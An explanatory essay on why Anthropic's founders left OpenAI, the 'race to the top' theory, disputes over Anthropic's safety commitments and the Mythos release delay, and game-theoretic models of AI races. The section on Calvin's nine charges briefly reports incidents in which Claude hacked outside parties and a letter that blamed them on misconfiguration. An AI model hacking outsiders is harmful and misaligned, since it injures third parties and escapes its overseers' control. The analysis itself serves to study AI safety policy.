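# Anthropic's founding break with OpenAI, and whether AI companies come to behave alike

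## Why Anthropic's founders left OpenAI

OpenAI and Anthropic are rival American companies that build the large AI models behind the chatbots ChatGPT and Claude. Like Google DeepMind, both are frontier labs, meaning companies that train the most capable AI models of their day. A group of OpenAI researchers and managers resigned at the end of 2020, started Anthropic early in 2021, and have presented it ever since as the more careful company. Any claim that the two companies have grown alike depends on how different they were at the start, which is hard to establish.

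In 2020 OpenAI was an unusual hybrid of non-profit and business. Its founders had set it up in 2015 as a non-profit laboratory to counterbalance Google. As the website Neuron Makers recounts, in March 2019 it created a "capped-profit" company under the non-profit's board so that investors could earn a limited return. Microsoft invested $1 billion that year. In May 2020 OpenAI introduced GPT-3, then the most powerful language model, and soon afterwards began selling access to its models, its first commercial product. The people who left to found Anthropic had built much of what OpenAI was starting to sell. Dario Amodei, the vice-president of research, had helped to lead the work on GPT-3. His sister Daniela was vice-president of safety and policy.

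### The quarrels of 2016 to 2020

Keach Hagey and Berber Jin of the Wall Street Journal wrote the fullest history of the split in March 2026, and the Greek newspaper To Vima carried it in full. They interviewed current and former employees of both companies and people close to the leaders. Most of their account therefore relies on what participants remembered, or chose to tell, six to ten years after the events, when the two companies had become bitter competitors.

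The story begins in 2016 in a San Francisco group house, where Dario and Daniela Amodei lived with Holden Karnofsky, the founder of a philanthropy and later Daniela's husband. Greg Brockman, one of OpenAI's co-founders, often visited. Brockman argued that if AI was going to change everyone's life, its makers ought to tell all 300 million Americans what was coming. Dario Amodei and Karnofsky doubted that it was wise to broadcast the most bullish forecasts, and Amodei wanted to tell the government first. Brockman later came to see this seemingly minor disagreement as a core difference between the two companies' philosophies, even though Amodei had by then become one of the loudest public voices on the dangers of AI.

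Amodei joined OpenAI in mid-2016, but two episodes in 2017 soured him on it. Elon Musk, then the main funder, asked Brockman and the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, for a spreadsheet of what each employee had contributed, and between 10% and 20% of a staff of 60 lost their jobs. Amodei thought this needlessly cruel. Then, in the autumn, an ethics and policy adviser Amodei had hired proposed that OpenAI could coordinate among AI companies, and eventually between those companies and the US government. The presentation gave Brockman the idea of raising money by selling artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system able to do most intellectual work as well as people can) to governments. He had in mind all the nuclear powers on the UN Security Council, so as not to upset the balance between them. Amodei regarded selling AGI to Russia and China as close to treason, and considered quitting.

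After Musk left in early 2018, Sam Altman took over leadership. Amodei agreed to stay if Brockman and Sutskever would not be in charge, and Altman promised that they wouldn't be. Amodei soon learned that Altman had also told Brockman and Sutskever they could fire Altman if they thought he was doing a bad job. Amodei thought the two promises conflicted.

The next fight was over the GPT models. Alec Radford, the researcher who had laid the groundwork for them, led the language project with Daniela Amodei. Brockman wanted to join. Dario, then research director, wanted to keep him out, and Daniela offered to step down rather than let him in. At a staff meeting, Dario listed the reasons for excluding Brockman. One was that Radford did not want to work with him, and Radford was mortified that Dario said so. Brockman did not join the project.

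Credit was another continuing source of conflict. Hagey and Jin write that Amodei was angry when he learned, from a request to check a slide, that Altman and Brockman were going to meet Barack Obama without him. In 2019 he asked to be promoted to vice-president of research and got the job. That November, Altman told the board by email that Amodei would get the same publicity as Brockman and Sutskever, and that he had agreed "not to denigrate projects he doesn't believe in". A few months later Altman accused both Amodeis of encouraging colleagues to send the board negative feedback about him. They denied it, and the meeting ended in shouting. When Altman asked the executives to review one another in writing in March 2020, Brockman accused Daniela of abusing her power to create bureaucracy, and she rebutted him point by point.

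Very little of this concerns safety in a technical sense. The arguments of 2016 and 2017 were about who should be told about a very powerful technology and who should be able to buy it. From 2018 onwards, the disputes were about who ran which project, who got the credit, and whether Altman kept his word. None was about a decision to train, test or release a particular model. This may be partly because interviewees find a shouting match easier to retell than two years of disagreement about research priorities.

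### Departure and first money

In late 2020 a group formed around Dario Amodei to start its own company, and Daniela led the exit negotiations with the lawyers. Altman went to Dario's house to ask him to stay. Dario said that to stay, he would have to report directly to the board, and that he could not work with Brockman.

The parting was cordial in public. OpenAI (2020) announced on 29 December that Amodei and a handful of colleagues were planning a project that would "probably focus less on product development and more on research". Altman said he looked forward to a collaborative relationship. Amodei, in remarks to staff that OpenAI published, spoke of "the same goal of safe artificial general intelligence to benefit humanity". In the same post, OpenAI made safety a key part of senior executive Mira Murati's new role, and Altman said the company's focus on safety research was stronger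 than ever.

How many people left depends on when one counts. Daniela Amodei has described a founding team of seven. Time's *Inside Anthropic, the AI Company* likewise reports that Amodei and six senior staff resigned, and that seven more soon followed. By June 2021, AI Business' *Eleven OpenAI Employees Break Off to Establish Anthropic, Raise $124 Million* (2021) counted the two Amodeis and at least nine others, while Tech Brew's *Ex-OpenAI employees create Anthropic, an AI safety and research startup* (2021) put the number of other OpenAI alumni at around 12.

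In May 2021, Anthropic announced a first funding round of $124 million, led by Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype (Anthropic, 2021). The other investors included Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. The published list included no large technology company, whereas OpenAI had the backing of one at the time.

### Three explanations

The founders' explanation has grown harsher over time. In the Future of Life Institute's *Daniela and Dario Amodei on Anthropic* (March 2022), the siblings described leaving mainly as an opportunity. They said that seven people who had known each other for years wanted to make a "focused research bet" on scaling plus safety, in an organisation devoted entirely to that bet. Their only complaint about OpenAI was that it was larger and less focused.

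In 2023 Amodei gave a slightly fuller version, which Fortune's *Anthropic’s CEO says why he quit his job at OpenAI* (2023) transcribed. He said his group had held two beliefs more strongly than most people at OpenAI. The first was that giving models more computing power would keep improving them, with almost no end. The second was that computing power alone would not give a model its values, so scaling also needed alignment or safety work. By March 2025, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, he was using the second belief to criticize OpenAI's leaders. He said they had generally accepted the scaling idea, but "we didn't feel that the leadership there was taking these things seriously", referring to the models' unpredictability and how people and states would use them. He declined to go into his reasons.

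Amodei may have felt freer to speak as the years passed. He also had more to gain from it, since by 2026 Anthropic was casting itself internally as the "healthy alternative" to its rivals. But the accounts stayed fairly consistent in substance. None of them has the founders leaving because OpenAI was building large models too fast, and the founders were the people who most wanted to build such models.

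The press had a different explanation in 2021. In the Financial Times on the day of the funding announcement, Waters and Kruppa (2021), in *Rebel AI group raises record cash after machine learning schism*, traced the split to "differences over the group's direction" after Microsoft's investment, citing two people familiar with the split. The software researcher Andy Matuschak copied the sentence into his notes (Matuschak (2023), in *Anthropic AI*). Microsoft plays no part in the third explanation, Hagey and Jin's reconstruction, in which the founders left over safety and also over power, credit and old personal grievances.

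The documents from the time only partly explain why Anthropic's founders left OpenAI. Altman's email of November 2019 shows that rank and publicity mattered enough for him to put the terms before the board. It also shows friction over Amodei's criticism of other people's projects. The announcements of December 2020 and May 2021 contain no complaint about safety, but people negotiating an exit through lawyers seldom publish one. The rest of the evidence is testimony. The Microsoft explanation comes from two unnamed people, though they spoke within months of the departures. Time's report that Amodei distrusted Altman and Brockman comes from one person who talked to him in 2020. The charge that OpenAI's leadership did not take safety seriously rests on Amodei's word, and he is now a competitor. OpenAI was doing some safety work. Tech Brew reported in 2021 that it was adding human reviewers and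 building a system to monitor how customers used its models.

Some later evidence makes it less likely that the distrust was only a private grudge. Fortune (2025), citing an Atlantic article by Karen Hao, reported that Murati told staff in 2023 that she was not comfortable with Altman leading the company to AGI, and that Sutskever said something similar. OpenAI had put Murati in charge of safety when Amodei left. However, an internal investigation after the board briefly removed Altman in 2023 cleared him of the accusations of dishonesty, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic reportedly views itself as the antidote to OpenAI's "tobacco industry" approach*. None of this is direct evidence about events in 2020.

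Safety and power are also hard to separate as motives here, even in principle. Someone who believes AGI could be catastrophic has a safety reason to want control over how a company builds it and to care a great deal whether its chief executive keeps promises, but someone who simply wants control will make the same demands. Amodei's condition for staying, a direct line to the board, fits both motives. Better evidence would be what he and his colleagues did once they had their own company and could not blame superiors for its decisions.

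### The parting memo

In his last weeks at OpenAI, Amodei wrote a long memo dividing AI companies into two types. Hagey and Jin describe the memo but do not reproduce it. A market company expects to improve the world by building and selling useful products, eventually including AGI, and he put OpenAI in that class. A public-good company would do safety research and deal with the dangers and opportunities of AGI. The ideal, he wrote, was a mix of 75% public good and 25% market.

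The memo connects the founders' explanation with the Financial Times's. A laboratory that has taken a billion dollars from an investor has a reason to build and sell products, and Amodei apparently objected to how much of OpenAI's purpose this had taken over. He accepted some selling, since he wanted a quarter of the new company to be about it. The difference he claimed between the two companies was one of proportion, which can shift over years without anyone deciding to change it.

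The ratio has obvious defects as a yardstick. Hagey and Jin do not explain what the percentages measure. They could refer to spending, staff, computing power or the weight each aim carries when the two conflict, and a company might pass on one measure and fail on another. The memo was also a private argument by one founder, so a company that departs from it breaks no public promise. And the test was too easy in 2021, because a company with no product meets the 75% share automatically. "We didn't have any idea about how we would make money," Amodei later told the journalist Jeremy Kahn (Kahn, in *Anthropic is all in on ‘AI safety’*). The ratio became a meaningful test only when Anthropic had customers, and within five years of the split its founders were lining up banks for a public share sale.

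### What Anthropic first promised

The public statements are more reliable evidence because anyone can check their wording. They are also more hedged than the company's later reputation might suggest. In the 2021 funding announcement, Amodei said that Anthropic would "concentrate on research in the immediate term". The stated goal was to build more capable and reliable systems and "then deploy these systems in a way that benefits people". Anthropic therefore planned from the start to deploy its systems, and limited the research phase to the near future.

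Amodei made the clearest early statement about competition in the 2022 interview with the Future of Life Institute. Amodei said Anthropic needed large models to study their safety, but "we shouldn't be racing ahead", building models far bigger than other organisations', or stirring up excitement about the latest advances. Anthropic should work on models "reasonably close to state of the art", set a good example and encourage others to follow it. People later disputed whether this amounted to a promise not to push the frontier.

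In the same interview, Daniela Amodei explained why the founders had made Anthropic a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must by law weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. She said that if profit and public benefit conflicted, the law would put public benefit first. As an example, she said Anthropic could hold back a model it thought unsafe, and shareholders could not successfully sue over the lost revenue. This example supports only the weaker claim that the law protects directors who choose caution, without requiring them to. She added that the structure otherwise had little bearing on decisions about products and revenue.

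Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) is the most complete of the founding statements. It gives the need to do safety research on frontier systems as a major reason for the company's existence. Anthropic argued that some dangers might appear only in models near human level, and that some safety methods work only on large models. It acknowledged that this research might speed up the arrival of dangerous technology, but said that too much caution would leave the most careful researchers studying obsolete systems. It also warned that rapid progress could set off races in which companies or nations deploy untrustworthy systems.

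The essay also reported that Anthropic had trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022, had chosen to use it for safety research instead of releasing it, and began deploying it once the gap to the best public models had narrowed. It then described two plans that are specific enough for an outsider to check. Anthropic planned to commit publicly to developing models beyond a certain level of ability only if safety standards could be met, and to let an independent organisation evaluate the abilities and safety of its models.

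In *Anthropic*, his notes on the essay, Matuschak found it unpersuasive on incentives. The founders wrote almost nothing about them, though the founders, funders, employees and company would all face enormous pressure to accelerate. They also did not explain why other laboratories would pay attention to Anthropic's safety work. The first objection is stronger, because the founders had at least talked about setting an example. But outsiders can infer little about the strength of commercial pressure from an intention to resist it, and the essay gives no mechanism for doing so.

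### What convergence would mean

Convergence here means that companies become more alike over time in what they do, regardless of how they describe themselves. It requires an earlier difference that has since narrowed, so similarity alone does not establish it. OpenAI and Anthropic already shared a technical approach in 2021 because the same people had developed it. If both still scale up language models, they have not converged in that respect.

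OpenAI and Anthropic can be compared in five respects. The first is the rules each company imposes on itself before it trains or releases a model. The second is whom it sells to and what it refuses to sell. The third is ownership, where the comparison starts with Microsoft's billion-dollar investment in OpenAI and the Anthropic funding round led by Tallinn. The fourth is lobbying. In 2022 Daniela Amodei, who had worked at the payments company Stripe, found it astonishing that AI, unlike financial services, was still largely unregulated. The fifth is how quickly each company builds and releases stronger models. The two could grow alike in one respect and apart in another, so a single verdict on whether Anthropic "became OpenAI" would leave out most of what is interesting.

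Companies can grow alike because the looser one adopts the stricter one's practice (upward convergence) or because the stricter one adopts the looser one's (downward convergence). They can end up looking equally similar either way, but the consequences for safety are opposite. Amodei claimed upward convergence in 2025, when he told the Council on Foreign Relations that Anthropic had often caused other companies to follow it. He acknowledged that "sometimes they do something great and we follow them", which would also be upward convergence, with OpenAI or another rival in the lead. Some conduct isn't obviously stricter or looser. For example, if both companies sell mainly to businesses, that doesn't make either one stricter.

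It is hardest to establish why the two companies share some practices. Fortune (2026) notes that both have signed voluntary safety commitments and have at times evaluated one another's models. Either company might have influenced the other, or governments and public opinion might have pushed both. In the same 2025 conversation, Amodei called the years since the split "almost a side-by-side experiment" in two ways of running an AI company. Such an experiment requires that the companies not influence each other, which conflicts with his claim that rivals followed Anthropic's example. The cause also affects how long a shared practice is likely to last. If OpenAI adopts a rule because Anthropic has it, OpenAI may drop the rule when Anthropic does, whereas a rule that both adopt because the law requires it can remain even if either company changes its mind.

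## The view that a careful company at the front raises the standard for all

Anthropic's theory of its purpose, which Dario Amodei calls the race to the top, is that a company that leads commercially and acts responsibly pushes its rivals to match its standards. He contrasts this with a race to the bottom, in which rivals each cut their safety effort because the others might gain by cutting theirs. If the theory is right, OpenAI and Anthropic should become more alike as their standards rise.

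### The argument step by step

Amodei gave the fullest version of this view in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). He starts from the premise that a sizable number of actors can build powerful AI, so one company staying out would not prevent it. He thinks a halt is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and because its benefits are so large. His next premise is that the size of the danger depends on how carefully developers train a model, what safeguards they add, how well they can inspect it, and whether they will hold it back when something looks wrong.

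A careful developer makes its own models safer, but that would achieve little if careless rivals carried on as before. The theory therefore depends on care spreading, and Amodei describes several ways it can. Other companies can adopt safety techniques once Anthropic publishes them. Responsible practices attract talented people, which gives competitors a reason to adopt similar ones. Detailed public analyses of risk help the rest of society oversee the industry.

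Amodei says many people have joined Anthropic because of a particular practice it was known for, and that he asks each of them to tell the companies they turned down that this was the reason. Once a few have done so, he says, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice, and customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. This is plausible, since frontier labs compete hard for researchers and many researchers care about safety. But Amodei doesn't name the practices, companies or dates, so outsiders can't check his account.

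The last step in the argument is that the careful company should be at the front. Anthropic's older reason for being there, that some safety research needs frontier models, has nothing to do with influencing rivals. Its newer reason is that a leading company can "pull others upward with more force". Big Technology likewise reported in a profile of Amodei that he hopes Anthropic's growing heft will help him influence the industry's direction. He admits that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. The theory depends on the influence on rivals outweighing this acceleration, but he does not estimate the size of either effect. He would count Anthropic as a success if total risk were lower than it would be without the company, which nobody can observe directly.

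Amodei says in a footnote that the race to the top still works to some extent for a company that isn't leading. If a company in close third place has most of the influence it would have as the leader, the theory justifies much less spending on computing power than if rivals followed only the leader.

### Outsiders, recruits and the "experiment"

*My understanding of Anthropic strategy*, an online post that predates the company's 2023 essay on its core views, set out the case as seven premises. Its writer was considering a job in Anthropic's operations team and had talked to people inside and outside the company. Four premises are technical: that nobody has a clearly better plan, that experiments on current models are the best source of information, that AGI will probably grow out of current methods, and that lessons from today's models will still apply to it. The other three are about Anthropic: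 that the gains for safety outweigh the harm from faster progress, that the company is willing to give up profit, brilliant recruits or investors' goodwill to avoid speeding up the field, and that it can change strategy if a better idea appears or its mission drifts.

The post also answers the worry about acceleration by arguing that OpenAI already intended to go as fast as it could, so one more competitor gave it no new reason to hurry and might even take some of its investors and customers. This argument was more persuasive when Anthropic was small, because a company far behind puts little pressure on the leader. But the theory requires Anthropic to be in front.

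One commenter on the post worried that a company doing harm overall could use good safety work to build the reputation it needs to hire people and raise money. Amodei describes the same recruitment effect but leaves out a drawback. A researcher who joins Anthropic because of its safety work may lead rivals to improve theirs, but also helps Anthropic build stronger models.

Joe Carlsmith is the sort of recruit the theory describes. He spent about seven years at Open Philanthropy, the foundation Holden Karnofsky helped start, and led a team studying how soon powerful AI might arrive and how dangerous it might be. Carlsmith (2025) recalls in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* that an early summary of the team's hypotheses was "AI soon, AI fast, AI big, AI bad". Karnofsky summarised and extended much of this research in a series of essays, *The Most Important Century*. Someone who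 accepts all four hypotheses, and doubts that anyone will stop the companies, has a strong reason to want careful people inside them. In November 2025 Carlsmith left to help design Claude's character at Anthropic. Neither man is a disinterested witness, since Carlsmith now works at Anthropic and Karnofsky is married to Daniela Amodei. Carlsmith's move is some evidence that Anthropic attracts people who worry about AI, but no evidence either way about whether rivals responded.

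Amodei has also appealed to results, telling the Council on Foreign Relations that the two companies were almost a side-by-side experiment. In June 2026, Business Today (2026) quoted him as saying that the market and "the court of public opinion" would show who won. The market can test one part of the theory, that caution need not ruin a company. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay published that September, Amodei (2026) wrote that one of Anthropic's aims was to prove this.

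By 2026, there was good evidence that Anthropic was succeeding commercially. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) noted that the company was preparing to sell shares to the public, had been profitable for two quarters in a row, and was "beating OpenAI at its own game". Karpf, a critic, took this as a reason not to let Amodei decide how fast the industry should go. Sales do not show whether Anthropic's models are safer or whether OpenAI has become more careful.

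### Calvin's nine charges

The most detailed public argument about the theory took place in October 2026, after the press obtained a draft AI safety bill that Anthropic had shared with a few congressional offices. Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal affairs team, defended the draft in a post. Mowshowitz (2026) disputed the post point by point in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Nathan Calvin, chief strategy officer of the advocacy group Encode AI, asked what kind of company Anthropic was, and *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists his nine charges.

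Four of the nine charges concern speed. Anthropic had set up a team to design its own chips, made deals for $500 billion of computing power, let Claude "lead" 26% of its AI development tasks, and spent heavily on computing to speed up its own research. Two concern its rules. Anthropic had dropped the unilateral commitments in its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) to slow down or stop, and had added a weaker "frontier compliance framework" that does not bind its internal use of models. The last three, which include the draft bill itself, concern what it told lawmakers and the public. Anthropic had written to Congress blaming a misconfiguration rather than misaligned goals for incidents in which Claude hacked outsiders, and later walked the letter back. It had also commented that "you can't do safety from second place".

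The Chinese news portal 凤凰网 reports in *Anthropic CEO长文硬刚！自曝雪藏Mythos 4个月，为AI安全自断财路* (2026) that Calvin added that if OpenAI had done these nine things, Anthropic's employees would have called them proof of OpenAI's greed. He was in effect accusing Anthropic of downward convergence.

Amodei replied on 21 October. According to Mowshowitz's summary, Amodei called the first four items ordinary business that predated his September call for a slowdown, and defended the two rule changes as necessary flexibility. He agreed that Anthropic could have handled the last three better, and took responsibility. He also said that much of what Calvin criticised followed from the race to the top, and that this approach is far more effective when the company practising it is at the frontier.

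His answer on speed is the least convincing part. In the September essay, Amodei gave AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI as his first reason for alarm, and said this was starting to happen at Anthropic too. At least two of the four items are examples of this. Their having begun before September may explain why Anthropic had not already stopped them, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic should continue them. The remark about second place is also hard to reconcile with the footnote he published a month later.

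Amodei replied with a list of his own, of nine decisions from the past year that he said had cost Anthropic commercially and made AI safer:

- supporting SB 53, California's AI safety law, and arguing for a stronger version of it
- putting very strict biological safeguards on its models
- delaying the general release of its Mythos-class models
- publishing the essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*
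- clashing with the Pentagon
- supporting controls on chip exports
- refusing to sell to companies under Chinese control
- publishing long reports on its models and their risks
- planning to give 5% of its shares to a public benefit fund

He said these "far outweigh" Calvin's list.

### Holding back Mythos

The delay of Mythos is the most important item. Mythos-class models are much better at hacking than Anthropic's earlier ones. Constantin (2026) reports in *I take responsibility* that Amodei said Anthropic first had such models in February 2026 but did not make them generally available until June, when stronger cyber safeguards were ready. Before June, Anthropic shared them only with a few cyber-defence partners. He said the delay had given many companies time to secure their systems before models with such abilities became common.

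Access remained uneven after June. On 9 June, according to 凤凰网, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with strict safeguards. It also released Mythos 5, with some restrictions lifted, to a small number of cyber-defence and infrastructure partners.

Amodei said Anthropic "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead." He did not estimate the lost revenue or the harm avoided. Four months probably overstates the delay, because any company needs some time to test a new model and prepare it for sale. But the lead was clearly valuable. Constantin notes that by October Anthropic was saying that a Chinese model, GLM-5.3, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws. If other companies could catch up within about eight months, even two extra months of waiting used up a significant part of Anthropic's lead.

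A company that cared only about profit might still have waited. If criminals had used its model for a wave of break-ins, it could have faced lawsuits, angry customers and government intervention. Mowshowitz thinks Amodei's decisions did come at substantial cost, but he suspects that in several cases other legitimate considerations left Anthropic little choice, partly in ways the public can't see. He doesn't say whether Mythos was one of those cases.

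### Which of the nine decisions are costly signals?

A costly signal is an act that shows a commitment is real because a company without the commitment would not accept the cost. An expensive decision is not always a costly signal, since companies spend money on many things they expect to be profitable.

The biological safeguards and Mythos pass this test best. Any large AI company would want some protection against helping to make a bioweapon, but Anthropic accepted filters strict enough to block a lot of legitimate research. Amodei says competitors sometimes use this as a selling point against the company. 凤凰网 reports that Anthropic changed the filters in August so that, in its own tests, they diverted about 85% fewer biology-related requests to a weaker model. That could be better engineering, a response to lost business, or both.

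Anthropic loses revenue by refusing Chinese-controlled customers, but the refusal also keeps its models away from potential competitors and pleases the US government. In its clash with the Pentagon, the company risked losing a large customer. Its public reports take staff time and sometimes contain embarrassing findings, though they also reassure the companies that buy Claude.

Export controls are a harder case. Anthropic doesn't sell chips, and the controls hold back its Chinese rivals, so a selfish company in its position might well support them. But OpenAI is in a similar position, and Mowshowitz says it has stopped supporting them. Supporting the controls may have had a downside for Anthropic, which needs chips. Fortune (2025) described Amodei's escalating war of words with Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia. OpenAI's actual behavior is better evidence here than a guess about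 what a profit-seeking firm would do.

The remaining items are weaker signals. In June 2026 Amodei publicly argued that the government should be able to block the release of a model. Such a power could hurt Anthropic badly, but publishing an essay risks little, and Calvin complained that the draft bill made the power very hard to use. Supporting SB 53 was politically risky when AI regulation was unpopular, though a company that already meets a standard loses less than others when the standard becomes law. The share donation was still awaiting shareholders' approval in October. It could be worth a lot of money, but it wouldn't change how Anthropic builds or releases models.

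Amodei's two arguments are also in tension, because safety must be expensive to prove Anthropic's sincerity but profitable for rivals to copy it out of self-interest. In February 2026 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that Anthropic's safety work made the "incredible" commercial pressure on the company even harder to bear, as Fortune (2026) reported. But he has also told Fortune of "synergies" between safety and sales, because "businesses value trust and reliability". *How Anthropic's safety first approach won over big business* (Kahn, 2025) likewise treated safety as part of the company's commercial appeal.

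Some practices may lose money while others make it, and the same practice may do both at different times. It might lose money this year and attract better researchers the next. But the race to the top works best for practices that eventually pay for themselves, and those are the weakest evidence of Anthropic's motives. Rivals have little reason to adopt a practice that keeps losing money unless a government makes them.

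### What have rivals copied?

The usual example is the safety framework, a company's published rules linking dangerous model abilities to required safeguards. Anthropic released the first one, its RSP, in September 2023. Anthropic wanted the RSP to be "exportable" (Anthropic, 2023), so it hoped from the start that others would copy it. The table gives the dates for this and three other practices that may have spread from Anthropic.

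| Practice | Anthropic | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Published safety framework | September 2023 | OpenAI, December 2023; Google DeepMind, May 2024 |
| Extra biological safeguards for a model that might help make weapons | May 2025 | OpenAI, July 2025 |
| Interpretability (studying how a model works internally) | From its founding in 2021 | OpenAI, before the split |
| Outside evaluators with employee-like access | Commitment in September 2026 | White House accord urging similar steps across the industry, by October 2026 |

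The order of the first two fits the theory, but the gaps are so short that the companies may have been working on the same thing at the same time. Governments were also pressing the companies on safety. The White House obtained voluntary safety commitments from the leading companies in July 2023, and before its AI safety summit that November the British government asked them to publish their safety policies. Dubach argues in *Two Anthropics* that similar frameworks do not prove that Anthropic caused a race to the top, because shared regulatory pressure could explain them too.

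Interpretability is a poor example, since Chris Olah led such work at OpenAI before he helped found Anthropic. Government support for the evaluators came so soon after Anthropic's commitment that it may be impossible to separate the two influences. The safety framework is therefore the best example of upward convergence, though the evidence for it is mostly timing. Testimony from people at OpenAI or Google DeepMind about why they wrote their frameworks would be much stronger evidence.

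### What would count against the theory

The clearest evidence against this view would be Anthropic moving towards its rivals' looser practices more often than they moved towards its stricter ones. *What could be more topical on the EAF…*, a critical dossier about Anthropic on an online forum, alleges that the positions of Anthropic's leaders "consistently shift in OpenAI's direction". Its examples come from someone trying to prove a case, so they can't show how often the opposite happened. The change to the RSP is a more serious problem for the view, because it weakened the practice that rivals are most often said to have copied.

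Rivals profiting from a refusal to copy Anthropic would also count against the theory, and by Amodei's own account they do to some extent with the biological safeguards. His September essay suggests that he doesn't expect example alone to be enough, since the same sentence that commits Anthropic to admitting outside evaluators calls on governments to require this of the other companies. This doesn't contradict his strategy, which always included advocacy. But if rivals change only when the law compels them, Anthropic could have got much the same result by lobbying, without building frontier models, unless lawmakers listen to it because it is at the frontier.

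The theory could also fail if Anthropic's practices spread but its success sped up the field enough to outweigh their benefit. In that case every company might be more careful than in 2021 and still have too little time to make much stronger models safe. Amodei's call for a slowdown is partly an admission that safety work was not keeping up. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company paused the general release of new advanced models on 30 November.

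In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026), the AI-risk researcher Nate Soares doubts that being safer than the competition is enough, even if Anthropic is safer. He argues that people who choose to build superintelligence because they can't stop the race have an even greater responsibility to do everything they can to change those circumstances. By that standard, Anthropic could improve its rivals' safety practices and still fail if it did not also use its position to try to end the race.

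## The view that competition makes companies alike: what models of a race show

On the structural view, who founded an AI company and why has little effect on how it eventually behaves. Companies that want the same prize and fear losing it to rivals will make much the same choices. If safety work slows companies down, they will all do less of it than they would like. Amodei expects a careful leader to make its rivals more careful, but on the structural view, pressure from those rivals will make the leader less careful. Anthropic could then come to resemble the company its founders left, even if none of them changed their minds.

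The case for this view comes mostly from game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. A game-theoretic model can show that a conclusion follows from certain assumptions, but not whether those assumptions fit OpenAI and Anthropic.

### A race between two companies

The numbers in this example are invented. Two companies compete for a prize worth 100. Each can be careful, or cut safety to go faster. If both do the same, each wins half the time, but if only one cuts safety, it wins 80% of the time. A careful winner never has an accident, but a winner that cut safety has a 5% chance (10% in the last column) of an accident costing 500. Each payoff is the expected prize minus the expected cost of accidents.

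| | Accident hurts only the company that causes it (5% risk) | Accident hurts both (5% risk) | Accident hurts both (10% risk) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both careful | 50 each | 50 each | 50 each |
| One cuts safety | 60 for the cutter, 20 for the careful company | 60 for the cutter, 0 for the careful company | 40 for the cutter, −20 for the careful company |
| Both cut safety | 37.5 each | 25 each | 0 each |

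In the first column, a company does better by cutting safety whatever its rival does. It gets 60 instead of 50 against a careful rival, and 37.5 instead of 20 against a careless one. The result is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both companies cut safety and get 37.5 each, although each would get 50 if neither did.

Sharing the harm does not solve the problem by itself. In the second column, a company that cuts corners alone still expects 60, because the damage to its rival does not reduce its own payoff. The careful rival now expects 0, since it will probably lose the race and may also suffer the accident.

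The answer changes when an accident that harms both companies becomes likely enough. In the third column, cutting against a careful rival brings only 40, so two companies that trust each other to be careful have no reason to cut. But if each expects the other to cut, it does better by cutting too. This game is called a stag hunt, after a story about hunters who can catch a stag only together but may each settle for a rabbit. With these numbers, cutting is the better choice whatever the rival does when the risk is below 7.5%, and the worse choice whatever the rival does when it is above 30%. In between, mutual care and mutual cutting are both stable. If an accident harmed only the company that caused it, the upper limit would be 12%. Sharing the harm therefore makes mutual carelessness harder to escape, because a company's own care can't protect it from its rival's accident.

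A philosophy teacher argues in the 2026 online essay *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* that the real race is a stag hunt for anyone who takes catastrophe seriously. In its model, each side either builds superintelligence or pauses. If winning has value W and a catastrophe does harm D, building alone is worthwhile only when the chance of catastrophe is below W/(W + D). That threshold is 50% if catastrophe is as bad as winning is good, 10% if it is nine times as bad, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad. Amodei and Musk have both put the risk at 10% or more, so by their own estimates an agreement to pause could hold if each side could verify the other's compliance.

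The most important factor is how the people in charge value the two outcomes. A commenter on the essay pointed out that a leader might expect superintelligence to save them personally from ageing and death. A leader who believes that may accept a much higher risk than the public would.

### More teams, more hostility, more information

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model of an AI race with any number of teams. Each team has a random level of capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's safety level is its chance of avoiding a disaster, so a winner with a safety level of 0.7 has a 30% chance of causing one. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 minus its "enmity" if another team wins safely. Enmity runs from 0, when the team doesn't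 care who wins, to 1, when a rival's safe win is as bad as a disaster.

The three researchers then worked out the equilibrium, where no team can gain by changing its own safety level. If nobody knows anyone's capability, each team's safety level is µ/(en), up to a maximum of 1, where µ is the range of possible capabilities, e is enmity and n is the number of teams. The table applies their formulas to a case where µ is 2, which means capability can make twice as much difference as dropping all safety.

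| Chance of disaster | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Enmity between teams always raises the risk or leaves it unchanged, and extra teams usually do too. Enmity here means minding who wins, so the bitterness between the leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic would be dangerous if it made each of them dread the other's success. Extra teams can lower the risk when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability. Only weak teams then gamble on safety, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams.

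More surprisingly, information about rivals can make teams less safe. A team that knows it is behind takes more risks to catch up, and a leader that sees a rival close behind cuts safety to stay ahead. When everything is public, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by enmity. At full enmity, a lead of 0.3 gives a safety level of 0.3 and a 70% chance of disaster.

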